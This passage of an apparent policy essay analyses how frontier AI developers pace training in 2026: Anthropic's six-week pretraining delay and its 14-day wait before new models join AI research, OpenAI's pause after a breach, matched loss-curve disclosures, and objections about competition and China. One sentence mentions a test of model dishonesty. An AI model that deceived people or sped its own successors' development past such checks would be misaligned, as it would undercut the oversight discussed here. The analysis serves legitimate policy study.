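| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
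| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improved model from January 2027 | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

By this estimate, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of that time. Research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods, an effect called overhang. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it would apply repeatedly and keeps each new model out of the research that produces the next one.

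Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six weeks. It also isn't designed to measure the benefit Anthropic wanted from the delay. If a thief would have stolen Anthropic's AI model in November but can't in January, the delay was worthwhile regardless of how fast research progressed in the meantime.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway, in which case it would have given up very little. Another commenter replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could settle the question more reliably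 by comparing the new start date with the company's earlier plans for its chips.

### Separating the causes

The main examples of restraint all have a measurement somewhere near them, but other causes were present too:

| Step | Measurement | Who had seen it before the step | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Tests of its ability to exploit software flaws | Anthropic | Publicity, limited computing power |
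| OpenAI's pause | Early evidence about Astra | OpenAI | The breach in July |
| Stronger safeguards for Astra | Tests against the Critical threshold | The public, in preliminary form | The breach, public alarm |
| Anthropic's delay | Its own and METR's estimates of its research speed | The public, in part | Staff pressure, expected laws, standing with customers and investors |

Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for restraint caused by publication. It began in November, the same month that METR's estimate appeared (on November 5) and produced embarrassing headlines. But Anthropic had seen most of the underlying evidence before the public did, and in September Amodei had already named faster progress as a reason to slow down. When he announced the delay, he cited the need for better security and alignment, not METR's result. Publication may have helped turn a general worry into a costly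 delay, but it is equally possible that Anthropic would have delayed even if METR had published nothing.

Incidents explain the timing of restraint better than measurements do. OpenAI stopped training after a breach that outsiders could see. Amodei cited the same breach in September and acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He said that no incident caused the November delay, but these events may still have influenced it.

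Pressure from staff is harder to trace. Staff who signed the July petition asked the government to act and did not threaten to strike or resign en masse, so companies faced no deadline. But developers compete for a small number of researchers, and Amodei's account of rivals copying whatever attracts recruits suggests that executives take staff opinion seriously. The petition's more than 1,200 signatures showed them that some of their own employees wanted a slower pace.

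Companies also had reason to expect new laws. The balance of power in Washington was about to shift after the midterm elections, as Lotz notes, and calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei spent much of his November essay on the design of a federal law, and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first attempt to follow it. A company that has already adopted a practice will find it easier to comply with a law that requires it, and can point to its own experience when legislators draft the details. OpenAI also wants government involvement, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing needs both collective action by developers and government measures that change their incentives.

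Anthropic had commercial reasons both for and against delaying. It announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, following a record offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A reputation for caution may appeal to business customers, and the money raised made it easier for the company to wait. But shareholders who invest in a company for its rapid growth usually want that growth to continue. Altman apparently saw this danger, since he said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

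Measurements probably had more influence on which precautions the companies chose than on when they acted. OpenAI learned from the tests of Astra that it needed stronger defences against hacking, and figures on how much models sped up research gave Anthropic a reason to keep new models out of that research for two weeks. Nobody can separate the effect of the measurements from other causes with much confidence, because there are so few cases and the companies reveal only some of their reasons.

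### Two loss curves and no common limit

The loss curves are the clearest case of one developer responding to another's measurements. Anthropic published its curve twelve days after OpenAI, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", so OpenAI's disclosure almost certainly prompted Anthropic's.

Anthropic may have had to reverse an earlier decision when it published its loss figures. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld them in early November and published them a month later, after its closest rival had published its own. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had also thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!", a comparison that a company that presents itself as responsible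 would rather avoid.

This is roughly how an assurance game should work, except that the companies matched disclosure rather than restraint. Disclosure is far easier to match, because a company gives up relatively little by revealing its position after a rival has, and it gains some goodwill. A company that holds back a model loses revenue for as long as it does so.

By early December neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had adopted a limit on loss. OpenAI then called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, with developers showing at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. It did not specify the first threshold or how to pass it, ai-today.org reports. Kaplan replied to Pachocki's suggestion by proposing other measures to track. Both companies had held back that year, but OpenAI's pause came months before its loss curve, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as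 the company's own initiative.

Two weeks is too short to expect much more, since pretraining a large model can take months and companies plan their use of chips well ahead. The evidence of restraint would be stronger if OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with its own, or if either company postponed a run and cited the other's figures as the reason. If a company instead brought a run forward after seeing its rival's curve, that would confirm the fear that disclosure speeds up the race, though the company probably wouldn't give that reason publicly.

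### Developers outside the exchange

Google is the most important developer missing from the published results. Mowshowitz asked it to publish its scores too, but it had not published a loss curve by early December. Google did sign the White House accord, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Google's earlier disclosure record is mixed. In 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the first safety report on the model.

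Meta and xAI have both signed the accord and published frameworks. Under Meta's framework, from February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. In August 2025 xAI set itself some numerical limits, which is unusual. One was that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. This limit is so loose that it shows a numerical limit means little when the company chooses the value itself.

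Chinese developers are not part of the accord, although one, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Several publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. If a company releases a model as it was before post-training, outsiders can calculate its loss on any text without the company's cooperation. In that narrow sense, Chinese models can be easier to measure than American ones. But outsiders can make this measurement only after release, and rivals learn nothing from it about the model the company is training next.

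With only two companies in the exchange, each can learn something about the other but must still guess about everyone else. If OpenAI were 90% confident that Anthropic would hold back, and 60% confident about each of Google, Meta and xAI, it would put the chance of all four holding back at about 19%, assuming their decisions were independent. Even if OpenAI were certain that Anthropic would hold back, the chance would rise only to about 22%. A company that needs all its main rivals to hold back therefore gains little from knowing one of them well.

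### Objections from both sides

Some critics, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Trump administration, suspect that the companies proposing pacing want protection from competition. A trillion-dollar company can more easily meet a requirement to host evaluators and write long safety documents than a new one can. Supporters reply that a limit at the frontier restricts the leaders first and gives others a chance to catch up. The effect on competition depends on whether the rules apply to every developer or only to those near the limit.

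Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different objection, to Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Amodei concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that being ahead also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to advance AI as well as a race to improve practices, which is not worthwhile if even its best practices are inadequate. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says it doesn't always do the right thing.

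The other common fear is that American restraint would hand the lead to China. Amodei shares this fear to some extent. He rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes restricting exports of advanced chips, seeking cooperation with China on safety, and using part of the American lead to slow down. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

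Lifland thinks it is far too small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland expects to need many years. Even a year or two is hard to fit into the American lead, because Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless chip controls widen that lead or Chinese developers also slow down, American companies could run out of time even if they measure honestly, trust each other and agree on a limit.
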